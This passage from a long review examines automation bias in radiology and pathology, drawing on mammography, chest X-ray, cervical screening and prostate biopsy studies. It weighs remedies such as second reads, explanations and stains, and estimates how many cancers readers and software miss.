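Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used a lower error rate. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, once without AI and three times with simulated AI results, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan to look for lung cancer. The AI results were wrong for 12 of the 90 X-rays. According to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, the radiologists' false-positive rate rose when the AI was wrong. Wrong results can evidently mislead readers even when the AI is usually right.

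### Looking at the image before seeing the output

Requiring readers to record their own answer first is the remedy pathology already uses in the second read. Casu recommends it to pathologists, arguing that people assess advice more critically once they have committed to a conclusion, but calls it only a "plausible strategy".

Studies of computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of marking software, provide some evidence against concurrent reads, in which radiologists see the marks from the start. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who used CAD this way read faster than they did without it but found fewer cancers. They also cite work in which poorly performing CAD software, used the same way, harmed radiologists' performance. To establish that second reads are safer, researchers would have to compare the two arrangements with the same software and images.

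Giving readers the chance to look first does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. In the experiment with 92 radiologists, the AI suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button. Participants opened it in 84 percent of cases, usually more than halfway through their time on the mammogram, so most had already examined the images. But they did not have to record a rating before clicking, and wrong suggestions still swayed them.

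Recording an answer may therefore be the part that matters. In the Paige Prostate study, pathologists had to record an answer and rarely reversed it, which fits this idea but has other possible explanations.

Committing to a first answer could also make people defend it against good advice when it is wrong, although the pathologists in that study often corrected their mistakes. The main drawback is the time a full unaided reading takes.

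### Explanations and warnings

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested explanations by randomly assigning participants to three groups. The first saw only the suggested category, the second could also open a heat map, and the third could open a heat map and a bar chart showing how features such as the shape and margin of a mass had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps and set the values in the chart. The groups did not differ significantly in errors.

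Participants opened the heat maps in 83 percent of the cases where they were available, and in about half of all cases they looked at the heat map before the suggestion. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9 percent of cases. The groups took about equally long, so the explanations added little time. But a heat map based on a wrong suggestion can draw the eye to the wrong place. The simulated system that Dratsch and colleagues used also displayed a heat map, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, and readers still followed its wrong suggestions.

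Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also tested warnings in a further four groups of their experiment. Before they began, participants watched a video about the potential of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or watched no video. Again there was no significant difference.

These null results don't rule out a modest effect. If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had 13 people, who together gave about 105 ratings with a wrong suggestion. The difference in accuracy between two groups of that size has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a rise in accuracy on wrong suggestions from 28 to 38 percent, which would make a few minutes of video warning well worthwhile.

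A later experiment found a large benefit from explanations. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in 2024 without AI, with AI, and with AI plus saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most influenced the AI's output. The researchers deliberately made the AI's advice discordant in some cases. Automation bias occurred in 36.1 percent of these cases without the maps and in about 17 percent with them.

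The results of the two experiments are hard to reconcile, but their designs may explain part of the difference. The six radiologists each read under all three conditions, and comparing readers with themselves can detect smaller effects than comparing separate groups. But they all worked at one centre, and readers who see the same mammograms three times may come to recognise the planted errors. With six readers, the habits of one or two can also change the result a great deal.

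Explanations probably work better against false alarms than against misses, because a heat map that misses a cancer gives the reader nothing suspicious to check. In the heat maps that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used, green meant that the AI expected no malignant tissue, so green over a cancer would repeat the AI's mistake.

Discouraging agreement with suggestions in general would not help either. When the 92 radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, they were right only 30 percent of the time, about the same share as among the pathologists in the laryngeal study. Readers need a sign of which suggestions to doubt. Rejecting a wrong suggestion may also take longer. Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion and still gave the right answer spent an average of 89 seconds on the mammogram, compared with 79 seconds for all mammograms.

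### Reliability warnings and thresholds

One possible sign is the AI's own estimate of its reliability. Dratsch suggested displaying it, according to Imaging Technology News (2023), and the laryngeal biopsy display already did. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a program for mammograms that indicates how far to trust its reading. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93 percent and a negative predictive value of 94.6 percent, which means that about 1 in 18 cases called negative were cancers. Fewer than 1 in 100 women in ordinary screening have cancer, so the test set must have contained a much higher proportion of cancers. Neither figure measures automation bias, which would require comparing readers who see the reliability estimate with readers who see the same AI without it.

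Software makers could also lower the threshold at which the AI marks something, so that it misses fewer cancers. Taib and colleagues favour this because their readers dismissed false marks fairly well, but it can produce many more false alarms. In the review of real screening examinations, lowering the threshold on Transpara's scale from high to low cut the pooled false-negative proportion from 0.12 to 0.02 percent but raised the false-positive proportion from about 11 to 72 percent. Per 1,000 examinations, the lower threshold would avoid about one miss and add roughly 610 false alarms.

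False marks also take time to dismiss. In the eye-tracking experiment, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI displayed no marks and 34 seconds when it displayed four or more. According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues therefore also advise against increasing the number of marks. The two pieces of advice conflict for any given program, because a lower threshold produces more marks, so following both would require more accurate software.

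### Keeping the AI result on file

Dratsch argued that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias, so another possible remedy is to make radiologists feel more accountable. But a stored AI result may increase the bias, because a radiologist who overrules a correct AI could later have to explain the missed cancer.

In their chest X-ray experiment, Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists in one condition that the AI results would not be saved. They also varied whether a box marked the suspicious area. But the AI missed an abnormality in only four of the 90 X-rays, so the six radiologists gave just 24 readings of those X-rays in each condition. The difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points, or somewhat less because the same people read in both. The experiment can suggest remedies to test, but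 it is too small to establish how well they prevent omission errors.

Deleting the AI results would also prevent a hospital from counting how often pathologists had followed wrong output or overruled correct output, and from reviewing those results when a missed cancer came to light.

### Training, practice without AI, and planted errors

Many recommendations call for training. Casu, chief medical officer of a company that sells AI software for pathology, wants pathologists to learn how AI systems fail and to practise on cases that the AI gets wrong. Casu bases these measures on human-factors research and does not claim that they have been tested. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, Paola Clauser asks for particular care in training young radiologists, who learn to read mammograms with AI already in use.

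The nearest thing to a test of training comes from outside radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with help from a language model. Half received the model's suggestions unaltered, and the rest received suggestions with serious errors planted in three cases. Those who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. The course therefore did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

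The course taught physicians about AI in general. Practice on cases that the AI gets wrong might help more, since pathologists rarely notice these errors at work, but it might also make them reject more correct output. A useful trial would measure both effects, preferably some months after the training, when its influence may have faded.

Regular practice without AI is meant to protect the skill that h0 depends on. The evidence that this skill declines comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers in Poland studied 1,443 examinations done without AI at four centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI aid. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as an early signal, since a change in the patients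 or the season could also have lowered the figure. The researchers also did not test whether practice without AI would have prevented the fall.

Clauser proposes that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. Hall quotes her warning that even experienced radiologists may not notice when a software update changes the AI's performance. Regular testing would show whether the AI had started to miss more cancers, which lowers safety whatever radiologists do. But the test doesn't involve radiologists, so it would not show whether they had stopped looking for those cancers.

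A laboratory could measure h0 by slipping slides with a known cancer and a deliberately wrong "not suspicious" result into its pathologists' ordinary work, then withdrawing them before anyone issued a report. Ten pathologists reading five such slides each would provide 50 readings, enough to estimate h0 to within about 14 percentage points. This estimate would be more precise than one from rereading the unflagged slides of 1,000 cancer patients, and would take far less work. The pathologists would have to know that the laboratory plants errors, and knowing this might make them search more carefully. The measured h0 would then be lower than it was before the planting began, but would stay lower only if the laboratory continued.

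## Cervical screening: trials of machine-selected fields and machine-cleared slides

The radiologists in those experiments could always see the whole image. In the 1990s, manufacturers began developing automation for cervical screening that selects which parts of a slide a person looks at. One system also identifies slides that nobody needs to look at.

In cervical screening, the laboratory spreads loose cells from the cervix on a slide. A cytoscreener, who is trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope for signs of high-grade precancer, which doctors can remove before it becomes cancer. Abnormal cells only suggest precancer, and only a biopsy can confirm it. Pathologists then grade it as CIN2 or CIN3 (cervical intraepithelial neoplasia), and "CIN2+" means CIN2 or anything worse, including cancer.

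### Selecting fields and clearing slides

Cytyc's *Imaging System*, the labelling for the ThinPrep system, describes how a slide is screened. The laboratory stains the slide with a special dye, and an image processor scans it. The software selects 22 fields of view based on features of the cells and the darkness of their nuclei, and stores their coordinates. A motorised microscope then takes the cytoscreener to each field in turn. If all 22 look normal, the cytoscreener can report the slide as negative without viewing the rest. If the cytoscreener marks any field as abnormal, the microscope guides them through the whole slide. Hologic (2023) describes a later version that still selects 22 fields.

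The software presents 22 fields whether or not the slide is abnormal, so a selected field does not signal an abnormality, and most fields contain nothing of interest. The software gives no result of its own, so the only available baseline is a person who reads the whole slide.

The other system, FocalPoint, ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. It assigns the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, to "no further review", and the laboratory may file these as negative without anyone reading them (unreviewed release). FocalPoint divides the remaining slides into five ranked groups and directs the cytoscreener to ten fields on each slide. Again, an abnormal field leads to a full reading.

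With both systems, cytoscreeners who skip the rest of a slide are following instructions, so their reduced search is not a sign of automation bias.

### The Manchester trial

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared both systems with manual reading at one large laboratory in Manchester. The trial was publicly funded, and the manufacturers took no part in running or analysing it. Of 72,837 slides, the researchers randomly assigned 24,566 to manual reading only and 48,271 to two readings.

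In the two-reading group, one cytoscreener first read the slide with automation. The slide then went back into the laboratory's ordinary work for a full manual reading. The manual reader didn't know the first result, or even whether the slide had already been read. To conceal this, the first reader left no ink marks, and the laboratory used the ThinPrep system's darker stain on all its ThinPrep slides.

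Each woman's care depended on the more serious of her two results. Women with high-grade cell changes had a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification) and, if necessary, a biopsy. Most women with low-grade changes had a colposcopy only if they also tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer.

Doctors confirmed CIN2+ in 707 women in this group.

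| | Manual reading positive | Manual reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Automation-assisted reading positive | 577 | 31 |
| Automation-assisted reading negative | 83 | 16 |

Automation-assisted reading detected 608 cases, 8 percent fewer than the 660 detected by manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). For CIN3 or worse, it detected 5 percent fewer. The figures are relative because women with two negative readings rarely had a colposcopy, so nobody knows how many cases both readings missed. If manual reading finds 79 percent of all cases, as an earlier estimate suggests, the sensitivity of automation-assisted reading is 6.3 percentage points lower.

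Specificity was slightly higher with automation, at 97.3 percent against 96.8 percent. With automation-assisted reading, 1,218 women without CIN2+ would have been referred to colposcopy, compared with 1,478 with manual reading, so false alarms fell by 18 percent while detections fell by 8 percent. Part of the lost sensitivity may therefore come from a stricter threshold for calling cells abnormal. Kitchener and colleagues did not think the reduction in false alarms justified the lost detections. They calculated that manual reading required 250 additional colposcopies to find 47 additional cases, a yield of 19 percent, which is about what the screening programme already accepted when it referred women with low-grade changes and a positive HPV test.

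The loss occurred even though a second screener checked the whole slide for about 90 seconds after a negative first reading, as English laboratories also do after manual reading. Of the slides that the automation-assisted process finally classed as high-grade, the first reader had called 21 negative. A laboratory that used automation without this second check would presumably miss more.

### Time saved and the price of a full reading

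Cytoscreeners timed at work took 1.3 minutes for a first reading with ThinPrep automation and 1.6 minutes with FocalPoint, compared with about 5.4 minutes for a full manual reading. A survey of whole working days found a smaller difference, with readings taking about 3 minutes with automation and 6.4 to 7 minutes without. After allowing for cytoscreeners' other duties, Kitchener and colleagues estimated that each could read 60 to 80 percent more slides a day with automation. Equipment costs used up most of the savings, so the cost per case of CIN2+ found was almost the same, at £2,892 with automation and £2,838 without.

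Adding the independent manual reading to automation-assisted reading revealed 83 more cases among 48,271 slides, or about one in 580. At 5.4 to 6.7 minutes a slide, each additional case took roughly 50 to 65 hours of full reading. Adding automation to manual reading revealed another 31 cases, which shows that manual readers also benefit from a second, separate reading.

### Wrong fields or misread fields

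To find out why automation-assisted reading had missed the 83 cases, two cytopathologists and the trial's laboratory coordinator re-examined the selected fields without knowing the earlier results. They could assess 61 of the cases. In 46 of these, the fields contained abnormal cells that the cytoscreener had overlooked or misjudged. In the other 15, the system had presented no abnormal cells, and FocalPoint had cleared six of those slides.

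So in three-quarters of the misses, the reader dismissed something the software had correctly flagged, and h1 is the chance of this error in the formula for missed cancers. Better selection of fields could have prevented at most the other quarter. Kitchener and colleagues mention an earlier study with a similar result, in which 31 of 37 missed slides had abnormal cells in the fields presented.

Cytyc's own test also suggests that the software rarely leaves out the important cells when there is an obvious cancer. On all 33 cancer slides, readers restricted to the 22 fields found cells abnormal enough to require a full reading. But these readers were counting abnormal cells on slides chosen because they showed cancer, which is easier than noticing a few such cells in a day's screening.

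The Manchester review probably overstates the readers' share of the loss. All its slides, including ten controls, came from women with CIN2+. Reviewers who knew or guessed this would be more likely to call a doubtful cell abnormal.

Manual readers missed 31 cases that automation-assisted readers found, and the review attributed all 31 to misreading. Automation-assisted readers would presumably have made about as many such errors without any influence from the software. Applying the review's proportions to all 83 automation-assisted misses gives about 63 misread slides and 20 on which the system did not present the abnormal cells. Subtracting 31 ordinary misreadings from the 63 leaves 32 additional ones. On this rough estimate, the system's failure to present abnormal cells accounts for 20 of the net loss of 52 cases, or about 40 percent, compared with about 25 percent of all 83 misses.

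Some of the additional misreadings had causes other than automation bias. The reviewers looked for reasons in 39 of the misread cases. In seven, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of the field. A manual reader moves across the slide in overlapping fields, so a cell at the edge of one is nearer the middle of the next, but the automated microscope jumps from place to place. In nine cases the fields contained few cells, and in six the cells formed dark, crowded groups. Such slides are difficult for anyone, but a manual reader can compare doubtful cells with the rest of the sample. In another nine cases the reviewers found no reason for the error, and these are the most likely to involve automation bias or simple inattention.

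Reading selected fields may make it harder to stay attentive. All five cytoscreeners who used these systems in Manchester found the work more monotonous than manual reading, and four found it harder to concentrate. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, a review article, instead lists less fatigue and better job satisfaction among the systems' benefits.

The trial's design may have made the cytoscreeners using automation less careful. They would have known that a colleague was going to read the same slide in full, whereas manual readers did not know whether anyone else had read theirs. Expecting another read had a similar effect on one pathologist in the English prostate study. Part of the 8 percent loss could therefore be due to the extra reading that protected the women in the trial, and that part might not occur in routine use.

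The Manchester results are a rare long-term test of Bainbridge's argument about growing trust, and they don't support it. Disagreements between the two readings were spread evenly over the three years, which also makes it unlikely that inexperience with the equipment caused the misses.

### Slides that nobody needs to read

The researchers could retrieve FocalPoint's rankings for 20,882 slides. The system had assigned 4,569 of them, or 22 percent, to "no further review". Because people read these slides anyway, the researchers could check what the laboratory would have missed by filing them unread. The cleared slides included 10 of the 321 known cases of CIN2+, or 3.1 percent. Four of the ten were CIN3 or worse, including one early invasive cancer, and the quick check of the whole slide missed all four.

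Most of the ten women were not attending for routine screening. Among routine samples, the cleared slides included 2 of 222 known cases (0.9 percent), though with so few cases the true share could be as high as 3 percent.

Among the 3,740 routine slides that FocalPoint cleared, there were two known cases, or about 1 in 1,900. Manual reading of all the routine samples left 24 known cases without a referral among about 35,900 slides, or 1 in 1,500. On this evidence, a slide cleared by FocalPoint was about as safe as one that a cytoscreener had read and passed, although with only two cases, the true rate for cleared slides could be several times higher. Both rates are also too low, because they include only cases found by another reading or examination. Kitchener and colleagues recommended following up women with cleared slides for three years, which would reveal some of the undetected cases.

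Clearing a fifth of the slides without a reader seems to have missed far fewer cases than guiding readers through selected fields on nearly all of them. A laboratory could combine automatic clearing with full manual reading of the remaining slides, and would not need the guided microscopes. The researchers advised against introducing automation-assisted reading but thought that "no further review" deserved further consideration.

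The result depends on clearing only the easiest slides. If the laboratory had also skipped reading the two lowest-ranked of the five remaining groups, it would have cleared 55 percent of routine slides but missed about 10 percent of the known cases.

### Studies that favoured automation

Many earlier studies found that automation increased detection. An Australian study by Davey and colleagues, which Kitchener and colleagues summarise, split each sample from 55,164 women between two slides. Reading one slide with ThinPrep automation detected 1.29 more confirmed cases of high-grade disease per 1,000 women than reading the other manually. But the manually read slides were conventional smears, in which blood and mucus can hide cells, while the slides read with automation were prepared by the newer liquid-based method, which produces a cleaner sample.

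A three-way comparison by Roberts and colleagues, also in their summary, separates the effect of slide preparation from that of automation. Across 11,416 samples, it recorded 28 false negatives with manually read conventional smears, 14 with ThinPrep slides read with automation and 9 with manually read ThinPrep slides. The cleaner slides could therefore account for all of the improvement. The difference between 14 and 9 may be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the Manchester result.

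Miller and colleagues compared slides read before and after a switch to ThinPrep automation, about 82,000 in one period and 84,000 in the other, and found that reports of high-grade changes rose by 42 percent. A rise in abnormal reports doesn't establish that readers found more disease, and the women screened or the laboratory's habits may also have changed between the two periods. Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, had 1,500 archived slides reread by both methods. Automation led to 20 percent more high-grade reports, but a set that small would contain few high-grade slides.

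The result of the American study in Cytyc's labelling is harder to dismiss, because readers saw the same 9,550 slides by both methods, 48 days apart. Sensitivity for high-grade changes was about 6 percentage points higher with automation. The confidence interval was −1.1 to +12.6 points, so a loss as large as the one estimated in Manchester seems unlikely.

The two studies defined disease differently. In the American study, a panel of three cytopathologists decided what each slide showed, without biopsies. In Manchester, 54 of the 83 cases that only manual reading detected had low-grade changes on the slide, and the biopsy revealed the more serious disease. The American panel would have classified most such cases as low-grade. But this can't fully explain the studies' different results, because with automation American readers also recognised more of the mildest abnormalities (82 percent,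 against 76 percent without it), whereas Manchester readers reported fewer low-grade changes.

A Scottish trial randomised about 110,000 samples to manual or ThinPrep-assisted reading. High-grade results were about equally common (1.38 percent manual, 1.45 percent automated), and the researchers concluded that automation was safe. A trial of this design that compared only high-grade results would probably have missed the difference in Manchester, where the rates were 1.28 percent manual and 1.21 percent automated. But the Scottish readers did not report fewer low-grade changes with automation either.

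The remaining disagreement may come from the readers. Manual readers called 4.5 to 9.2 percent of slides low-grade, depending on which of the six Scottish laboratories they worked in. Laboratories with such different thresholds may also respond differently to selected fields. A hospital using the same software could therefore get a different result from the published one, and would have to measure its own.

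### Galleries of selected cells

Newer systems image the whole slide and use AI to pick out suspicious cells, which the reader sees on a screen as a gallery of small pictures. Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA authorised in 2024, works this way. A gallery can centre each suspicious cell in its own picture, which should prevent readers from missing cells at the edge of a field. But readers see less of a cell's surroundings than they would in a microscope field, unless they open the full image. They can also still pass over abnormal cells that the software has correctly selected, which was the main source of error in the Manchester trial.

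*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* reported that, in a Chinese cohort of 0.7 million women, AI-assisted reading was more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading, with little loss of specificity. Cytologists confirmed more than 99 percent of the results that the AI had classed as normal, and the researchers suggest that AI could exclude most women with normal slides. High agreement is weak evidence for this when disease is rare. In the Manchester trial, only about 1.3 percent of routine samples came from women with known CIN2+, so almost 99 percent of slides picked at random would have come from women without known CIN2+. The important figure is the share of all precancers that the cleared slides contain, which the Manchester researchers reported for FocalPoint.

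*Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* reports a randomised observational trial that tested AI and cytopathologists separately and together. For recognising slides with at least slightly atypical cells, the AUC was 0.944 for the AI alone, 0.959 for cytopathologists alone and 0.995 for cytopathologists with AI. Cytopathologists using the AI had similar sensitivity to the AI alone but higher specificity, so their review helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, as in the Paige Prostate study. These results concern grades of cell change, and the Manchester trial showed that low-grade changes can accompany high-grade disease.

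The time savings resemble those of the older systems. In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, a pathologist took an average of 137 seconds per slide with a microscope and 44 seconds with a program called AICyte. The pathologist reported high-grade changes in 48 of 485 cases with the microscope and in 53 with AICyte. The similar counts are reassuring, but over a third of the cases involved atypical glandular cells, which are uncommon in screening, so the pathologist had good reason to stay alert.

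### From loose cells to biopsies

The software in the Manchester trial is two decades old, and current AI probably selects cells better. That would reduce selection errors, but not necessarily reviewers' misreadings of the selected cells.

A cervical slide carries cells from all over the sampled area, so the software can succeed by finding a few of many scattered abnormal cells. In a prostate biopsy, a small cancer may occupy a single spot, which the software has to find. The pathologist then judges how the glands are arranged as well as what individual cells look like, so cropping the image to a small field would probably do more harm than in cervical screening.

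Cervical screening differs most from prostate biopsy in the consequences of a miss. At the time of the trial, the English programme invited women aged 25 to 49 every three years and women aged 50 to 64 every five, so a precancer missed in one round could still be found in the next. Kitchener and colleagues modelled 10,000 women over their lifetimes and predicted 69 cancers and 12 deaths with manual reading, against 72 cancers and 13 deaths with automation. In the model, repeated rounds therefore offset much of the loss from automation at a single reading. A man whose prostate biopsy is wrongly reported as benign may already have cancer, and no screening programme will automatically invite him for another biopsy.

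Cancer is also much more common in biopsies. Suppose software clears a fifth of the slides and these contain 0.9 percent of all disease, as with FocalPoint's routine samples. The laboratory would expect to miss about 0.1 of the 13 precancers in 1,000 cervical slides, but nearly three of the 300 slides with cancer in a set of 1,000 prostate slides.

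## Use in hospital laboratories, and what an independent first reading costs

In the Manchester trial, a second full reading revealed what automation-assisted readers had missed. Hospitals rarely read a slide twice, so they learn much less about what their pathologists and software miss. The NHS prostate study shows how much a hospital can learn during routine work.

Browning and colleagues followed prostate biopsy reporting in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol for about two years from June 2022. They collected 1,613 cases, averaging eight or nine slides each, and pathologists used AI when reporting 1,049 of the cases. All 11 pathologists specialised in urological disease. Public money paid for the study. Paige helped design it and write it up but did not analyse the results.

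The hospitals introduced the software in stages. Pathologists reported 564 cases without AI as a baseline. After a short pilot, two hospitals reported 386 cases as second reads, and all three then reported 604 cases as concurrent reads. The paper labels the hospitals A, B and C but does not identify which is which.

### What the second read changed

In the second-read stage, pathologists finished a case, including any stains and second opinions, and locked their report before opening the AI output. If the output differed from their report on whether the case contained anything suspicious, or on the highest Grade Group, they had to resolve the difference with an antibody stain or a colleague's opinion. Differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5 were exempt because they rarely affect treatment.

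The final report differed from the locked one in 21 of the 386 cases (5.4 percent). Nineteen changes were to the grade, one was from benign to cancer, and one was from benign to atypical small acinar proliferation. Local boards of specialists judged that five of the changes (1.3 percent of cases) could have affected the patient's care. For example, one man's Grade Group fell from 3 to 2, which made active surveillance an option, and another's rose from 2 to 3, which ruled it out. One of the five involved the tiny focus that a pathologist had seen and left for the software to flag, so that change was only partly due to the software.

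In 10 of the 19 grade changes, the final grade differed from the AI's proposal. In two of these, the first pathologist chose Grade Group 3, the AI proposed 4, and a colleague's opinion brought the grade down to 2. The colleague's grade became the final one in 18 of the 19 cases. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from consulting a colleague, with the AI selecting the cases. Pathologists often disagree about grades, so second opinions on randomly chosen cases would also have changed some grades, but the study did not make that comparison.

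The protocol required adjudication in 142 cases where the pathologist and the AI disagreed, and the pathologist's original diagnosis and grade stood in at least 121 of them. This suggests that pathologists who have committed to an answer do not readily give it up, though the colleagues they consulted could see both their answer and the AI's.

The study cannot show how many changes were for the worse. To avoid delaying reports, the hospitals did not ask an expert panel to establish the right diagnosis, and Browning and colleagues use the final report as the reference standard. If a pathologist replaced a correct grade with a wrong one, the change would look the same as an improvement.

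Grades may change more often when pathologists don't have to consult a colleague. In *Influence of artificial intelligence assistance on Gleason grading*, Dutch specialists changed the Grade Group in 30 of 182 biopsy entries with tumour (16 percent) after seeing the AI output. Eleven of these changes were between Grade Groups 1 and 2. The specialists changed their decision on whether tumour was present in only 4 of 283 entries. In the NHS study, grades changed in about 6 percent of cases with cancer, but that figure covers only the highest grade in each case, so it is not directly comparable with the Dutch one.

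### Faster reports and fewer stains

With concurrent reads, the mean time from a sample's arrival at hospital A to the signed report fell from 163 to 131 hours. Adjusted for the mix of diagnoses, the reduction was 30.1 hours (95 percent confidence interval 19.5 to 40.7). Hospital C had a similar reduction that could be due to chance, and hospital B had none. Two pathologists there report every case in time for a scheduled meeting, so faster reading would not necessarily produce an earlier report.

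Very little of the 30 hours can be reading time. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* found that a pathologist spent an average of 17.9 minutes on a prostate case without extra stains and 33.4 minutes on one with them. Most of the turnaround time is waiting. Part of the reduction probably came from ordering fewer stains. The share of cases with an antibody stain fell from 39 to 24 percent at hospital A, from 26 to 14 percent at hospital B, and from 40 to 21 percent at hospital C.

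Browning and colleagues think pathologists ordered fewer stains because the AI made them more certain. This is a gain only if the certainty was justified. A stain can reveal a cancer that both the pathologist and the software misjudged on the standard slide. A pathologist reassured by the absence of a flag may skip the stain that would have exposed the mistake.

The researchers also compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so other changes in the laboratories could have contributed to the difference, although the researchers report no major ones.

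### The same software with fewer recorded errors

Hospitals A and B used the same software for second reads and concurrent reads. Pathologists overruled the software in the final report much less often when they could see its output from the start.

| Hospitals A and B | Second read | Concurrent read |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 386 | 493 |
| AI flagged the case, final report benign | 22 | 13 |
| AI flagged nothing, final report cancer or atypical | 11 | 2 |
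| Overruled in total | 33 (8.5%) | 15 (3.0%) |

At hospital A, the share of benign cases that the software left unflagged rose from 59 percent (95 percent interval 42 to 74) to 90 percent (80 to 96). These intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although Browning and colleagues attribute the higher rate of false alarms in the second-read stage mainly to the small number of benign cases.

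The patients may have differed between the stages. The researchers suggest that pathologists may also have overthought doubtful cases during the second reads. Nine of the 11 cases that the AI seemed to miss in that stage were atypical rather than definite cancer.

The reference standard may also have shifted towards the AI's output. In the concurrent stage, pathologists wrote the final report with that output available, and the protocol did not require them to investigate disagreements. Whenever a pathologist accepts a false alarm or overlooks a cancer that the AI missed, the study counts the AI as correct. Automation bias would therefore make the software look more accurate. The published data cannot show how much of the difference, if any, arose this way.

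Such data don't show cancers that both the AI and the pathologist miss. In the concurrent stage, 114 cases at the three hospitals had no AI flag and a benign report. The study counts them all as correct, and its protocol required no further check. If a few contained cancer, the hospitals might find out only when a patient's blood tests worsened or a later biopsy showed it.

Browning and colleagues compared the proportions of cancer, atypical and benign cases before and after the introduction of AI and found no significant change. But each group at hospital A had only about 300 cases, so the share with cancer could have changed by six percentage points without reaching significance. The comparison would therefore reveal missed cancers only if they were very common.

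The study's entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), states that patients face no risks because they receive the usual standard of care and experts make all the decisions. The study could not test whether this protection worked for cancers that both the pathologist and the AI missed.

### Trials that stained the negative cases

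In the two CONFIDENT trials at the University Medical Center in Utrecht, when pathologists using AI saw no cancer on the standard slides, the laboratory added an antibody stain that makes tumour cells easier to see. The stain could reveal cancer that both the pathologist and the AI had missed.

van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, tested AI on sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that drain a breast tumour. Metastases there usually affect treatment. Isolated tumour cells, in clusters of up to 0.2 mm, usually do not, unless the patient had drug treatment before surgery. The pathologists considered it impracticable to switch between AI and unaided reading from case to case, so the trial alternated every two weeks. They read 100 specimens with a Visiopharm program that outlined suspicious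 cells in yellow, orange or red, and 90 without it.

Using AI, the pathologists saw no tumour in 85 specimens, but the stain revealed tumour cells in ten of them. Eight contained only isolated cells, and two contained micrometastases, which measure less than 2 mm. One micrometastasis lay in tissue damaged by cautery, and the software had missed it too. The software had outlined the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist missed it. Without the stain, all ten specimens would have looked like correct negative reports.

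Pathologists working without AI missed more tumour than those working with it. The stain revealed tumour in 15 of the 71 specimens they had read as negative, including seven micrometastases and one larger metastasis. They found 7 of 14 micrometastases, compared with 8 of 10 for the pathologists with AI, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few cases.

In the AI group, the pathologists found tumour in 15 of the 25 specimens that contained it, fewer than the 18 in which the software outlined it. They must have passed over at least three correct outlines. But the software also drew an average of about ten false outlines per slide, so its output could not have replaced the pathologist's judgment.

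AI saved few stains, because about two-thirds of the specimens contained no tumour and still needed a stain. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that AI saved about €3,000 over the trial, in which stains cost €33,275. Their main result, a 32 percent lower risk of needing a stain to detect a metastasis, depends on an adjustment for the larger metastases in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the reduction was 9 percent and could be due to chance.

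They propose that laboratories using AI stain apparently negative specimens only if the patient had drug treatment before surgery. This would raise the estimated saving per 100 specimens from €1,500–3,500 to €7,500–12,500, so most of the saving would come from doing fewer of these checks. They argue that the risk is small because the software missed only one of 24 micrometastases, and that one could not be seen on the standard slide. But patients depend on the pathologist's report, and pathologists using the software missed two of ten micrometastases.

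The check is expensive, though. At the trial's average cost, staining the 85 specimens would total about €18,000, or €9,000 for each micrometastasis found.

Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) ran the prostate trial with 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer (*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*). AI reduced the risk of antibody stain use per patient found to have cancer by 45 percent and saved €1,700. Pathologists in the comparison group assessed both standard and antibody-stained slides, whereas those with AI ordered antibody stains for slides they read as negative and otherwise only when needed. Part of the saving may therefore come from the different ordering procedure, which could be adopted without AI.

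A stain can help establish whether cancer is present, but not what grade it is. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, an article on the Utrecht trials, points out that grading and estimates of cell percentages have no comparable reference standard in routine work. If the pathologist and the AI agree on a wrong grade, no routine stain will reveal the mistake.

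### A day's slides read both ways

A second read takes longer than an unaided one because the pathologist does a full reading and then consults the AI. A concurrent read can save time, but the pathologist no longer evaluates the slide independently.

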